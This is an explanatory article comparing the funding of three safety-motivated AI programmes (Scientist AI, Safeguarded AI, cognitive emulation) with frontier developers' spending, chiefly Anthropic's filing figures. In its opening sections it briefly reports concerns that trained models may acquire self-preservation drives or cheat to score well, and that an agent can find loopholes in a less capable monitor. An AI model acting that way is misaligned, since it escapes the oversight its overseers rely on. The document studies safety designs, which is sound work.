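# Funding of safety-motivated AI architecture programmes compared with frontier training budgets

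## The programmes and the kinds of spending compared

Safety-motivated AI architecture programmes (safety programmes) are funded efforts to build AI with a different design or training objective from the models now on the market, because their founders expect the result to be safer. The three main programmes are Scientist AI, run by the Montreal non-profit LawZero; Safeguarded AI, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); and cognitive emulation, developed by the London start-up Conjecture. They began with tens of millions of dollars or pounds. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Whether a safety programme could produce a competing paradigm, meaning a way of building general AI that could replace the dominant one, depends partly on the size of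 this gap, which varies greatly with the kinds of spending counted.

The dominant training method has two stages. In pretraining, a developer gathers an enormous body of text and adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a neural network until the network predicts well which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or carries out tasks, people or automatic tests score each attempt, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours gave much the same outline in a 2026 interview with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero. Bengio objects that both stages leave a model with goals nobody chose. A network that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and one that learns to score well may learn to cheat, or to seek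 whatever helps it score. Conjecture's founders complain that developers get more capable systems out of this process without understanding them any better.

### Three proposed changes

Scientist AI would keep today's neural networks and most of the raw text but change what the network learns to do. Its core, the Predictor, receives a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the output might be 0.05. The data is sorted before training. Proven theorems, the outputs of programs and direct measurements count as facts, while nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a certain person said a certain thing in a certain place. If a thousand web pages call the Earth flat, the network learns about the people who wrote them and must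 still estimate the Earth's shape. In the notation of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the Predictor's answer Q(y | x) should approximate P₀(y | x, Dₙ), the probability of statement y in context x for an ideal reasoner who starts from prior beliefs P₀ and updates them on a dataset Dₙ of n records. Training may use only the fit to that fixed dataset, with no signal about a prediction's later effects in the world. LawZero's researchers expect a network trained without such a signal to develop no goals of its own.

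The Predictor can also serve as a guardrail, a separate system that estimates whether an AI agent's proposed action is harmful and can block it. Software around the Predictor uses it to estimate the probability of harm if the action goes ahead and the probability otherwise, and refuses the action when the difference passes a threshold. The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, so that a rise in risk from one in a million to one in a thousand counts about as much as a rise from one in a thousand to one in two. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the programme's first full statement, names two further uses, as a tool for scientists and as an aid to building more capable AI safely. Bengio has since added a more ambitious goal, an agent that derives its decisions from the Predictor's answers.

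Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor. The proof covers hidden goals, but not misuse by people or errors caused by too little data or computing. The paper lists requirements for the sorting step but gives no finished algorithm, so LawZero has to pay for developing one as well as for computing.

Safeguarded AI aims for mathematical proofs about what a system will do. People and AI agents would together write a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, then a specification of acceptable behaviour, and finally a certificate, which is evidence that the system meets the specification. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, its director, Nora Ammann, offers as one form of specification an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing. If a neural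 network controls a power grid, proving directly that it keeps the grid stable may be infeasible. But an AI system can search for a certificate, in this case a mathematical function whose existence implies stability, and a small trusted program can check the function with far less effort than the search took.

In its original 2024 plan, ARIA wanted to show that frontier AI could do useful work behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only when the proof is valid, and it set aside £18 million for the fine-tuning (further training of existing models) this would need. It has since moved the money into tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, frontier models advanced faster than the agency had projected, and a better toolkit now looks more useful than specialised AI systems to operate it. The demonstrations will concentrate on cybersecurity. Safeguarded AI is now a different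 architecture only in a loose sense, since it uses frontier models unmodified and verifies their output.

Cognitive emulation would limit AI to humanlike reasoning at a roughly human level. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the aim as systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Developers would emulate the sequence of thoughts, regardless of how neurons produce it. They would build a system from simpler parts and keep track of every place where they still rely on a network whose workings nobody understands. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) adds that developers would use language models sparingly, each for a specific and predictable task, and that users could read and correct the steps. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), by two of the founders, Leahy and Alfour, recasts the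 idea as "cognitive software". This would consist of instructions like those one could write on a sheet of paper for an intern, which engineers would develop, test and maintain like other programs.

Conjecture conceded from the start that this was a slower path to powerful AI. It drew a comparison with chess, where Deep Blue took a lot of custom human work and was far weaker than the later and in some ways simpler AlphaZero. The company also kept most technical details private because other developers were racing, so outsiders have little basis for estimating what a full system would cost.

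### A new model or an added layer

A programme's budget depends mainly on whether it must train a large new model or can attach something to models that others have already paid for.

LawZero could train Scientist AI from scratch or fine-tune an existing model. Only training from scratch satisfies the conditions of the safety proof, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it should cost about as much as training any comparable model, because the network and training techniques stay the same. Fine-tuning an existing model on the sorted data with the new objective would be much cheaper, but LawZero would lose the mathematical guarantee and have to rely on tests of honesty instead. The guardrail would be the easiest option for companies to adopt, since they can add it to the monitors they already run, and LawZero has chosen to start with it. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the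 world from AI* gives the immediate goal as a tool that attaches to existing models, though Catherine Saine, a vice-president at LawZero, told the outlet that the organisation still sees "multiple pathways" for the eventual use of its work.

It is unclear how much less computing a good guardrail would need than a full agent. Bengio expects it to need less because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also warns that an agent can find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself, and he agreed with Wiblin that a Scientist AI monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing required. These positions are compatible only if recognising a harmful plan takes much less ability than devising one. If it does not, the guardrail would have to be a second frontier model. Bengio expects the full agent he eventually wants to need about as much computing as the best current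 systems, which is more than LawZero can afford.

Safeguarded AI has clearly been an added-layer programme since its change of plan. It funds mathematicians, software engineers and teams that try the tools on real systems. As frontier models improve, they can use its toolkit more effectively, at no cost to ARIA.

Cognitive emulation is harder to classify. Its small, narrow-purpose models suggest modest training costs, but Conjecture's *Our Story* describes a company that builds its own suite of language models and puts cognitive emulation on top. The approach also isn't an add-on to other companies' products. An anonymous reader of *Cognitive Emulation* on the forum LessWrong objected that a small organisation gains influence through components others can add to their own systems, and that this proposal would matter only if Conjecture succeeded extraordinarily well. The comment carries little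 authority, but its financial point is sound. A guardrail that works moderately well may find buyers, whereas a complete replacement has to become good enough for people to switch to it, and somebody has to fund the years before that.

### Five measures of spending

Suppose a frontier developer called Acme spends $500 million this year on its final training run, the single large computation that produces the model it releases. It spends $5 billion on research compute, which covers all computing for research and development, including experiments, failed runs and the final run. Its total operating cost, the cost of running the whole company for the year, is $10 billion. This consists of the $5 billion for research compute, $3 billion for inference (running finished models, for customers or for its own staff), and $2 billion for salaries, offices and other expenses.

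Acme also pays $20 billion for a data centre and its chips, due to open next year. This is capital expenditure, money that buys long-lived assets. Acme pays the full amount now, but its accounts spread the cost over the years of use, so a data centre with a five-year life will add $4 billion a year to operating costs once it opens. Acme also signs a contract to buy $50 billion of computing from a cloud provider over the next five years. This is a compute commitment, and none of it counts as an expense this year.

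The safety programme in this comparison is also imaginary. A government has pledged it up to $100 million over five years, and the programme spent $10 million in its first year.

| Measure of Acme | Amount | Multiple of the programme's $100 million pledge | Multiple of the programme's $10 million of yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $0.5 billion | 5 | 50 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | 50 | 500 |
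| Total operating cost | $10 billion | 100 | 1,000 |
| Capital expenditure | $20 billion | 200 | 2,000 |
| Compute commitment | $50 billion | 500 | 5,000 |

Acme's spending on research compute is ten times the cost of its final training run, and its commitment is ten times larger again. The choice of figures can therefore make the programme look like a serious rival or hopeless. Comparing its whole pledge with one training run gives a gap of five to one, while comparing a single year of its spending with five years of Acme's contracts gives five thousand to one. On a yearly basis, Acme's commitment averages $10 billion and the programme's pledge at most $20 million, a ratio of 500 to one.

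The rows also cannot be added together, because they overlap. Research compute includes the final training run, and operating cost includes research compute. As Acme uses its cloud contract, its payments become operating cost, while the cloud provider records the chips as capital expenditure. The same chip can therefore be counted in the provider's capital expenditure, in Acme's commitment and, later, in Acme's research compute.

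The safety programmes' figures also need careful reading. LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. This is a ceiling on future funding, not the amount LawZero has spent, and the headline gives it as "$300M" without specifying Canadian dollars. When Wiblin put LawZero's funds at around $100 million, Bengio replied that philanthropy had supplied about US$35 million and that talks with governments were continuing. ARIA's £59 million covers a programme running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, or roughly £17 million a year, and in May 2026 the agency had yet to allocate part of the money for applications. ARIA also moved £18 million from fine-tuning to tools, which did not increase the programme's total.

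The right Acme figure for comparison depends on what the challenger is trying to do. A group that copies a known recipe can skip most of the failed experiments, so the cost of the final training run is a reasonable first estimate of its computing bill. A group with an untested training objective has to find out what works, as Acme's researchers do, so its yearly spending should be compared with a year of Acme's research compute plus its researchers' pay, since grants have to cover salaries too. Neither figure suits an added layer such as ARIA's toolkit, which involves no final training run. Its nearest counterpart would be whatever Acme spends on checking the output of its own models, which is some part of the $10 billion operating cost.

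## Grants and investment behind the safety programmes

### LawZero

LawZero opened in June 2025 with a staff of about 15 and about US$30 million in donations, which it expected to last roughly 18 months. That implies spending about US$20 million a year, or more than US$1.3 million per original employee, far more than even a well-paid researcher costs. LawZero must therefore have planned to spend much of the money on further hiring, computing, or both.

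Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that LawZero's total funding had passed US$35 million by late August. The Gates Foundation had just given it a grant for new benchmarks and algorithms, the size of which LawZero did not disclose. Since the total had grown by about US$5 million in the two months after launch, the grant was probably not much larger than that. Donations had barely grown by the time Bengio spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2026, although LawZero then had about 30 employees. At the rate of spending planned at launch, US$35 million would last until about March 2027.

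*Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported in February 2026 that LawZero was raising money to grow to more than 200 staff. It attributed this to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, who also said the federal government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero. Such a letter records that a funder plans to contribute, but usually doesn't commit the funder to an amount. In the same month, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI, which lists LawZero's work only as a potential area for future cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

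Seven months later, on 16 September 2026, the two governments announced their commitment of up to C$300 million at All In, an AI conference in Montreal. Germany will pay half, or €100 million, according to *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, an AFP report on Unternehmen-Heute. That leaves about C$150 million for Canada. At 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, the full amount is roughly US$215 million, about six times what LawZero had raised from private donors.

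Germany's digital ministry told AFP that its half of the money would support research and development at an office LawZero plans to open in Berlin. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero also wants to use the funding to enlarge its international research team and set up dedicated computing in Canada with two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. If Germany's money is all spent in Berlin, Canada's half will have to cover most of that computing as well as the growing staff in Montreal.

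The AFP report does not say when the money will be paid and mentions no conditions apart from the German site. In research grants, "up to" commonly means that the funder will repay approved costs up to a limit, or will release each instalment once the recipient has reached an agreed milestone. In both cases, a recipient that hires more slowly than planned gets less than the maximum. A later government may also cut the programme.

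Depending on the payment period, C$300 million could greatly expand LawZero's budget or do little more than secure funding at the original level. Over three years, it would provide C$100 million a year, several times LawZero's launch budget. Over ten years, it would provide C$30 million a year, or about US$21 million, almost exactly the rate at which LawZero planned to spend its first donations.

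The planned hiring would also absorb much of the money. If each employee costs C$300,000 a year, including overheads, a staff of 200 would cost C$60 million a year and use up the entire C$300 million in five years, leaving nothing for computing. A staff of 30 would cost C$9 million a year, and most of the money could go to Hypertec and 5C. LawZero will presumably settle somewhere in between, but it cannot sustain both the staff that Solomon described and a large computing budget unless it raises more.

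Both governments have reasons to fund Scientist AI that do not depend on it outperforming other systems. The alliance they launched in February is meant to strengthen domestic AI and reduce dependence on foreign technology, and Solomon presented the LawZero funding as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms". Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, described the project to AFP as an alternative to autonomous agents that may prove uncontrollable. A funder with these aims can be satisfied with good research, skilled jobs and a data centre at home. The governments will therefore probably wait longer for results than venture capitalists would. For the same reason, their commitment is weak evidence that their experts think the design can compete with frontier models.

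### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI has £59 million in public funding from ARIA, which Parliament created to fund ambitious research that others would not. ARIA originally divided the programme into three technical areas. One would build software tools for writing mathematical models of a system and checking proofs about it. Another, machine learning, would adapt frontier AI to work with those tools. The third, applications, would test the two together on problems such as balancing an energy grid or planning clinical trials.

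ARIA opened the tooling area with a first call worth £3.5 million (ARIA, 2024). It planned to spend £19 million on machine learning. Up to £1 million would fund as many as five teams to develop proposals for three and a half months, and a single non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million to do the work. If the £59 million includes all of this, £36.5 million remained for the rest of the tools, the applications and any central costs.

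In its April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA said the £18 million would fund a team to train AI for each step of the programme's method: helping experts write the mathematical model, reasoning from it consistently, and finding proofs that a plan was safe or that its risk stayed below a chosen level. The team would also train a controller, for example to run a power grid, with a more cautious backup to take over whenever the safety check failed.

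ARIA wanted the work funded by the machine-learning award to answer the economic objection that training an AI to provably meet a safety specification would not be competitive, even if people could write the specification mathematically. This made the award more directly relevant than anything else in the programme to whether a safer kind of AI can compete. ARIA planned to compare the resulting systems with agents built from ordinary language models, both on performance and on how well they handled unexpected conditions.

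Even so, the team planned to start mainly from existing frontier models, copying one and fine-tuning the copies in several ways, rather than train a new base model. The award would not have had to pay for pretraining, but it was small for the remaining work. Spread over 2026 and 2027, it came to about £9 million a year. That would have had to cover researchers, computing and strong security, which was needed because ARIA thought the results could do serious harm in the wrong hands. ARIA (2025), the call for the main award, also required a UK base and a credible ability to recruit world-class machine-learning researchers, whom frontier developers want too.

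ARIA never made the award. It stopped the competition shortly before 1 October 2025, when applications were due to close under the April timetable. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview with David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, recounts the decision. Dalrymple told colleagues that they would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, which the April call had listed as a possible outcome. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

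Dalrymple's main reason was the pace of frontier AI. Each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, also suggested rapid progress. It now seemed likely that many of the skills ARIA wanted to fund would soon appear in commercial models without its help.

ARIA later gave two further reasons, both about policy. It had hoped that a working demonstration would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. On its programme page, ARIA adds that the original plan wrongly assumed that developers might keep high-risk AI from open release. Demonstrating a safer way to deploy AI reduces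 overall risk less if people can get the same capabilities without the safeguards.

Dalrymple's argument is persuasive for Safeguarded AI, but not for every safety programme. Frontier developers were already training models to write code and proofs for commercial reasons, so ARIA could reasonably expect to get those abilities without paying for them. LawZero has less reason to wait, because its Predictor depends on an unusual training objective and an unusual way of sorting data, and better commercial models would not supply either. They might still help LawZero's researchers work faster or give them a stronger model to fine-tune.

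The episode also shows that frontier AI can change faster than a small public programme can award its grants. ARIA published its plan in early 2024, opened the machine-learning competition in April 2025 and expected the work to finish at the end of 2027. The plan's assumptions about frontier AI had failed before the main grant was due to start. A larger budget would not have prevented this, but with a faster selection process the programme might have produced some results before the plan changed.

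The £18 million went to the tooling area, where ARIA broadened its goals beyond controlling physical systems to include checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Mathematicians are working on a common language for describing these systems and their uncertainties. Engineers are designing a database that many AI agents can use at once and that can reject new entries without a valid proof. Other teams are building interfaces that help people inspect the specifications, since a proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. ARIA also funds six teams from economics, law, philosophy and related fields to study questions such as who should decide which risks are acceptable.

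Under the original timetable, the organisation with the £18 million award would also have taken over maintenance of the software in the autumn of 2027. Without that award, ARIA will need to find another maintainer for the tools when the programme ends a few months later. ARIA says it will develop them into open infrastructure that others can use, but research toolkits tend to become unusable quickly if nobody maintains them.

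ARIA made less drastic changes to the applications area, letting teams that already had contracts finish their projects. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with industrial partners. But ARIA dropped the planned second round of grants, from which it had expected deployable products or real pilots by the end of 2027. It turned to cybersecurity instead, partly because experiments on software give results faster than experiments on power grids.

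A funding call that closed in July 2026 sought "Blue Teams" to build security-critical software and prove key properties of it, and a "Red Team" to attack the results. ARIA is now accepting further Blue Team proposals on a rolling basis. These teams will work in eight-week cycles and use AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise take too much labour, and a central partner will attack each system they hand over. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects and may make no awards in some rounds.

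The approach has a precedent in HACMS, a project run about a decade ago by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that used proofs to make software much harder to attack. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, is now ARIA's chief executive. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall as the first demonstration. It would protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on. Work of this kind could be valuable whichever way of building AI prevails, and its success would be little evidence that another way could replace the dominant one.

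The programme may even strengthen the dominant method. ARIA will release the toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple expects frontier developers to use it as a source of training tasks. A proof checker is an unusually good scorer for reinforcement learning because a model has to be right in every case, not just in a few tests. Dalrymple describes this as a benefit for both sides, since models that are better at proofs would make the toolkit more useful. In competitive terms, part of a safety programme's budget may end up improving frontier developers' products.

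ARIA never planned to spend any of the £59 million on training a new kind of general AI model from scratch. Under a looser definition of a new architecture, which includes fine-tuning existing models into a new kind of system, it planned to spend £19 million, or 32% of the budget. ARIA cancelled £18 million of that before any work began, so at most £1 million went to teams writing proposals. The mathematical theory in the tooling area might one day support a different architecture, but ARIA is paying for it as a way to check what existing models produce.

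### Conjecture

Conjecture is a private company funded by investors, and it does not have to disclose how much they invested. Company directories often put the total at US$25 million; Rocketlist, for example, gives this figure without a source. Conjecture's filed accounts do not include the total raised, but they can be used to check it roughly.

Endole's *Conjecture Ltd* summarises those accounts up to the end of 2024. It also lists year-on-year changes, so readers can work out the position a year earlier.

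| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £7.7 million | £2.9 million |
| Total assets | £8.9 million | £4.3 million |
| Total liabilities | £21.1 million | £0.4 million |
| Net assets | −£12.2 million | £4.0 million |
| Employees | 25 | 21 |

Conjecture's liabilities fell by almost £21 million in a year in which its total assets fell by less than £5 million. It had far too little cash to repay that much. The most likely explanation is that most of the debt was really investment. Start-ups often raise early money through agreements that count as debt in the accounts until they convert into shares. In January 2024 Conjecture filed a resolution and new articles of association, as companies commonly do when they change their share structure. But Endole lists only one shareholder, which would be unusual after an ordinary conversion involving many investors, so the company may have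 reclassified the agreements as equity without issuing shares yet. The investors could also have given up their claims.

All these explanations imply that investors had put in about £20 million, or around US$26 million at the exchange rates of the time, so the directories' figure of US$25 million is plausible. It is still an inference, because the liabilities will have included some ordinary bills, and any shares that Conjecture had sold earlier for cash would add to the total.

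On the same reading, Conjecture lost about £4.6 million in 2024, or some £200,000 per employee. Salaries and overheads would account for most of that, leaving perhaps £1 million or £2 million for computing. From its founding in March 2022 to the end of 2024, the company would have used up about £17 million of investors' money. These are the only figures for any of the three programmes that are close to a record of actual spending, and they cover the whole company, including work unrelated to cognitive emulation.

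At the rate Conjecture used cash in 2024, its remaining £2.9 million would have lasted about seven months. Yet the company was still active when it filed these accounts in October 2025, and Rocketlist shows 18 employees and six vacancies. It must have found new income or investment, or cut its costs sharply.

It is uncertain whether Conjecture still works on cognitive emulation. Rocketlist's profile lists it as current work, but the profile also repeats the wording of a standard UK industry code, which suggests that someone compiled it from public registers and older descriptions. Leahy and Alfour's 2024 roadmap is better evidence, because it continued the idea under the name "cognitive software". With about 20 employees and a few million pounds a year, Conjecture could develop tools and small demonstrations of the idea, but it could not also have trained a large model of its own.

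### What the totals leave out

None of these totals separates spending on staff from spending on computing, and that split determines what a programme can attempt. Twenty million pounds can employ a research group for several years or pay for a few large experiments, and the announcements rarely commit the recipient to either.

The totals also omit what a programme gets from others for little or no money. According to BetaKit, LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, and many of LawZero's researchers have links to the institute. LawZero therefore drew on years of publicly funded training and research that came before its first donation. A programme that fine-tunes an existing model gains even more from others' work, but it depends on the model's owners continuing to make it available.

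Changes in funding do not reliably show whether a technical approach works. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award before anyone had tried the work, so the cancellation is no evidence that the design would have failed. The economic objection that ARIA wanted to answer is no closer to being resolved than it was in 2024. LawZero's larger funding commitment is not clear evidence of technical success either, since it followed a political agreement between two governments and may reflect their interest in domestic AI as much as any laboratory result.

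The table lists donations, pledges, budgets and estimated spending separately, because no programme has ever had their combined total available.

| Programme and source of money | Amount | Status | Period | Staff | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero, private donors | More than US$35 million by August 2025 | Raised | From June 2025, at a planned US$20 million a year | About 15 at launch, about 30 in 2026 | Developing Scientist AI |
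| LawZero, Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million, half from each | Pledged in September 2026 | Unclear | Target of more than 200 | Researchers, Berlin office, computing in Canada |
| Safeguarded AI, ARIA | £59 million | Budgeted, with part still unallocated in May 2026 | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Outside teams under contract | Verification tools and cybersecurity |
| Machine-learning award within Safeguarded AI | £18 million of the £59 million | Cancelled in 2025 and moved to tools | Planned for 2026 and 2027 | One non-profit, never chosen | Fine-tuning frontier models |
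| Conjecture, investors | About £20 million, inferred from accounts | About £17 million used by the end of 2024 | From March 2022 | 21 in 2024 | The whole company, including cognitive emulation |

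## What frontier developers' accounts show

The best evidence on frontier spending is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so it is more reliable than a leaked forecast. However, the interim figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

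### Anthropic's computing bill

The most useful line in Anthropic's accounts is "compute and infrastructure expense", which covers computing for both research and customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile of the company, gives a figure of $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone, more than the previous two quarters together.

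Anthropic's use of computing grew less in the third quarter than its spending on it. About $5.0 billion went on short-term contracts, which the company said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. If the short-term price was twice the long-term one, the third quarter's computing would have cost about $7.4 billion at long-term prices, still roughly a third more than the $5.6 billion spent in the second quarter.

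This premium also affects the safety programmes, because a group that rents a modest number of chips for a year or two cannot offer a supplier the long contracts that lower the price. Unless LawZero's Canadian partners or its government funders arrange better terms, LawZero will probably get less computing per dollar than Anthropic.

In 2023 the gap was far smaller. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that spending at $433 million in 2023 and at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. LawZero's government commitment of C$300 million, or about US$215 million, would have paid for about half of Anthropic's computing in 2023. If the spending quadruples every year, a fixed pledge shrinks by three-quarters relative to it in twelve months. LawZero can still run the experiments it planned, but by the time it finishes,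 developers will have spent far more on the models it hopes to compete with.

### How much of the bill is research

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports Anthropic's estimate that most of its first-half computing bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving users of Claude, its AI model. A third of $8.945 billion is $3.0 billion, so at least $6.0 billion went elsewhere. Some of this may have paid for staff to use Claude for ordinary office work, but it is reasonable to treat nearly all of it as research compute.

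A split between research and customers differs from a split between training and inference, because some inference is done for research. This includes the many attempts a model makes at each task in reinforcement learning, and the use of Claude by Anthropic's own engineers to write research code. The split between research and customers is better for a comparison with safety programmes, because LawZero has no comparable customer base.

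The comparison should also include researchers' pay. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half, so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion. About $8.0 billion of that was for things other than computing, such as salaries, payment in shares, marketing and offices. The full research budget for the half-year was therefore between about $6 billion, if none of the $8.0 billion was for research, and about $14 billion, if all of it was.

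Anthropic's customers now pay for this research. They paid $16.3 billion in the first half, while the computing needed to serve them cost less than $3.0 billion. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing, Parekh (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. This rose to about 58 cents in the third quarter, when the expensive short-term contracts began, but operations still generated $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months.

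At Anthropic, a better model brings in more customers, whose payments help fund the next one. A safety programme has no such income. Its grant runs down as it works, and a good research result brings in more money only if it impresses a funder. The two therefore differ in how they are funded as well as in how much money they have, and a single large grant to a safety programme would not remove that difference.

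### The safety programmes' money in days of spending

Anthropic's computing cost about US$49 million a day in the first half of 2026. The US$30 million LawZero started with would have covered about 15 hours of that, and the whole C$300 million commitment a little over four days. By the third quarter the daily cost had risen to US$107 million, and the same commitment would have covered two days.

The table repeats the calculation for the other programmes, at US$1.30 to the pound. The middle column counts only research compute, assumed to be two-thirds of the first-half bill. Customers used less than a third, so the actual times were probably somewhat shorter.

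| Programme money | All compute, first half (US$49 million a day) | Research compute, first half (US$33 million a day) | All compute, third quarter (US$107 million a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero's launch fund, US$30 million | 15 hours | 22 hours | 7 hours |
| LawZero's government commitment, up to C$300 million | 4.3 days | 6.5 days | 2 days |
| Safeguarded AI, £59 million | 1.6 days | 2.3 days | 17 hours |
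| Conjecture's investment, about £20 million | 13 hours | 19 hours | 6 hours |

Counting only research computing, rather than computing for customers as well, makes the safety programmes' money last 50% longer. Switching between the first-half and third-quarter figures makes a bigger difference.

These comparisons are slightly misleading in both directions. They set money meant to last several years against a few days of a frontier developer's spending, which makes the programmes look smaller than they are. They also assume that all of each grant could buy computing, which makes the programmes look larger. If LawZero spent half of the C$300 million on staff, the other half would equal one day of Anthropic's third-quarter bill.

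Comparing annual rates avoids the first problem. The table shows Anthropic's spending alongside LawZero's launch rate of about US$20 million a year and the full C$300 million spread over five years, which is about US$43 million a year.

| Anthropic's spending at an annual rate | Amount | Multiple of LawZero's launch rate | Multiple of C$300 million over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute, first half of 2026 | At least US$12 billion | 600 | 280 |
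| All compute, first half of 2026 | US$18 billion | 890 | 420 |
| All compute, third quarter | US$39 billion | 2,000 | 920 |
| Total operating cost, third quarter | US$70 billion | 3,500 | 1,600 |

At first-half rates, research compute and researchers' pay, the closest match for LawZero's work, came to between US$12 billion and US$28 billion a year. That is roughly 300 to 650 times what LawZero could spend each year if the government money were spread over five years. The ratio is presumably higher at third-quarter rates, but it is uncertain how much of the added computing went to research.

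The three safety programmes together have been spending roughly US$48 million a year, an amount Anthropic spent on computing in about 11 hours of the third quarter. The total adds LawZero's planned rate of spending at launch, ARIA's average annual budget over its programme and Conjecture's estimated loss in 2024, so it combines plans with accounts and covers different years. No plausible correction would change its order of magnitude.

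These figures cover only one company. Including OpenAI, Google and other developers would make the gap several times larger, and that total would be the right one for estimating what share of the world's AI research goes to safer designs. But a programme trying to compete at the frontier needs a model comparable to one developer's best, so the relevant comparison is with one company's spending rather than the whole industry's.

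### Commitments and cash

Reported totals for what Anthropic has promised to pay in future are far larger. They range from $542 billion to $895 billion, largely because they include different contracts at different dates.

The lowest total for Anthropic's planned compute spending comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which adds two groups of contracts. The first group, worth $417 billion, starts in 2026 or 2027 and lasts between one and twenty years, and the second, worth $125 billion to $150 billion, starts between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gets $630 billion by adding seven agreements for computing services and leased equipment. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, even if it has no use for the capacity.

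In an earlier newsletter post in *AI*, Parekh (2026) used a draft of the filing to reach a total of $750 billion. The post listed the deals by supplier and included up to $150 billion still under negotiation. A week later, when the published version was available, both Parekh and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at about $800 billion. Forlini also mentions $125.2 billion in five-year leases for Anthropic's own data-centre project and up to $120.5 billion in deals with SpaceX. If the $542 billion to $567 billion excludes these, adding them gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which would explain most of the difference. But some of the leases may already be in the smaller sum, so the match could be a coincidence.

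The amendment of 2 November replaced these estimates with the company's own total of $895.4 billion. It counts purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic had signed by the end of September or shortly afterwards, including short-term contracts and leases that have not yet begun. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure.

The $895.4 billion is more than 4,000 times the government's commitment to LawZero, but the payments stretch to 2045. According to the timetable in Sacra's profile, about half, $447.5 billion, is due before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year, and $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September. The twelve-month figure is the most informative because it can be compared with current spending. It is about three-quarters more than the annualised third-quarter computing bill. Some of the money may buy equipment with a longer life, but Anthropic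 plainly expects its computing to keep growing fast.

Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives a larger figure of $146.6 billion, which includes money the company could borrow under an existing credit line. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. These sums would comfortably cover the next year's commitments, but meeting those due by 2031 would take much more revenue or further fundraising.

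By Parekh's account, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash. It had therefore become one of the leading developers after using a net total of only about $9 billion of outside money. Tully gives a lower cash figure of $122 billion, which would raise the amount used to about $19 billion. On these figures, Anthropic used between 44 and 90 times the C$300 million promised to LawZero, a much narrower gap than any in the annual table.

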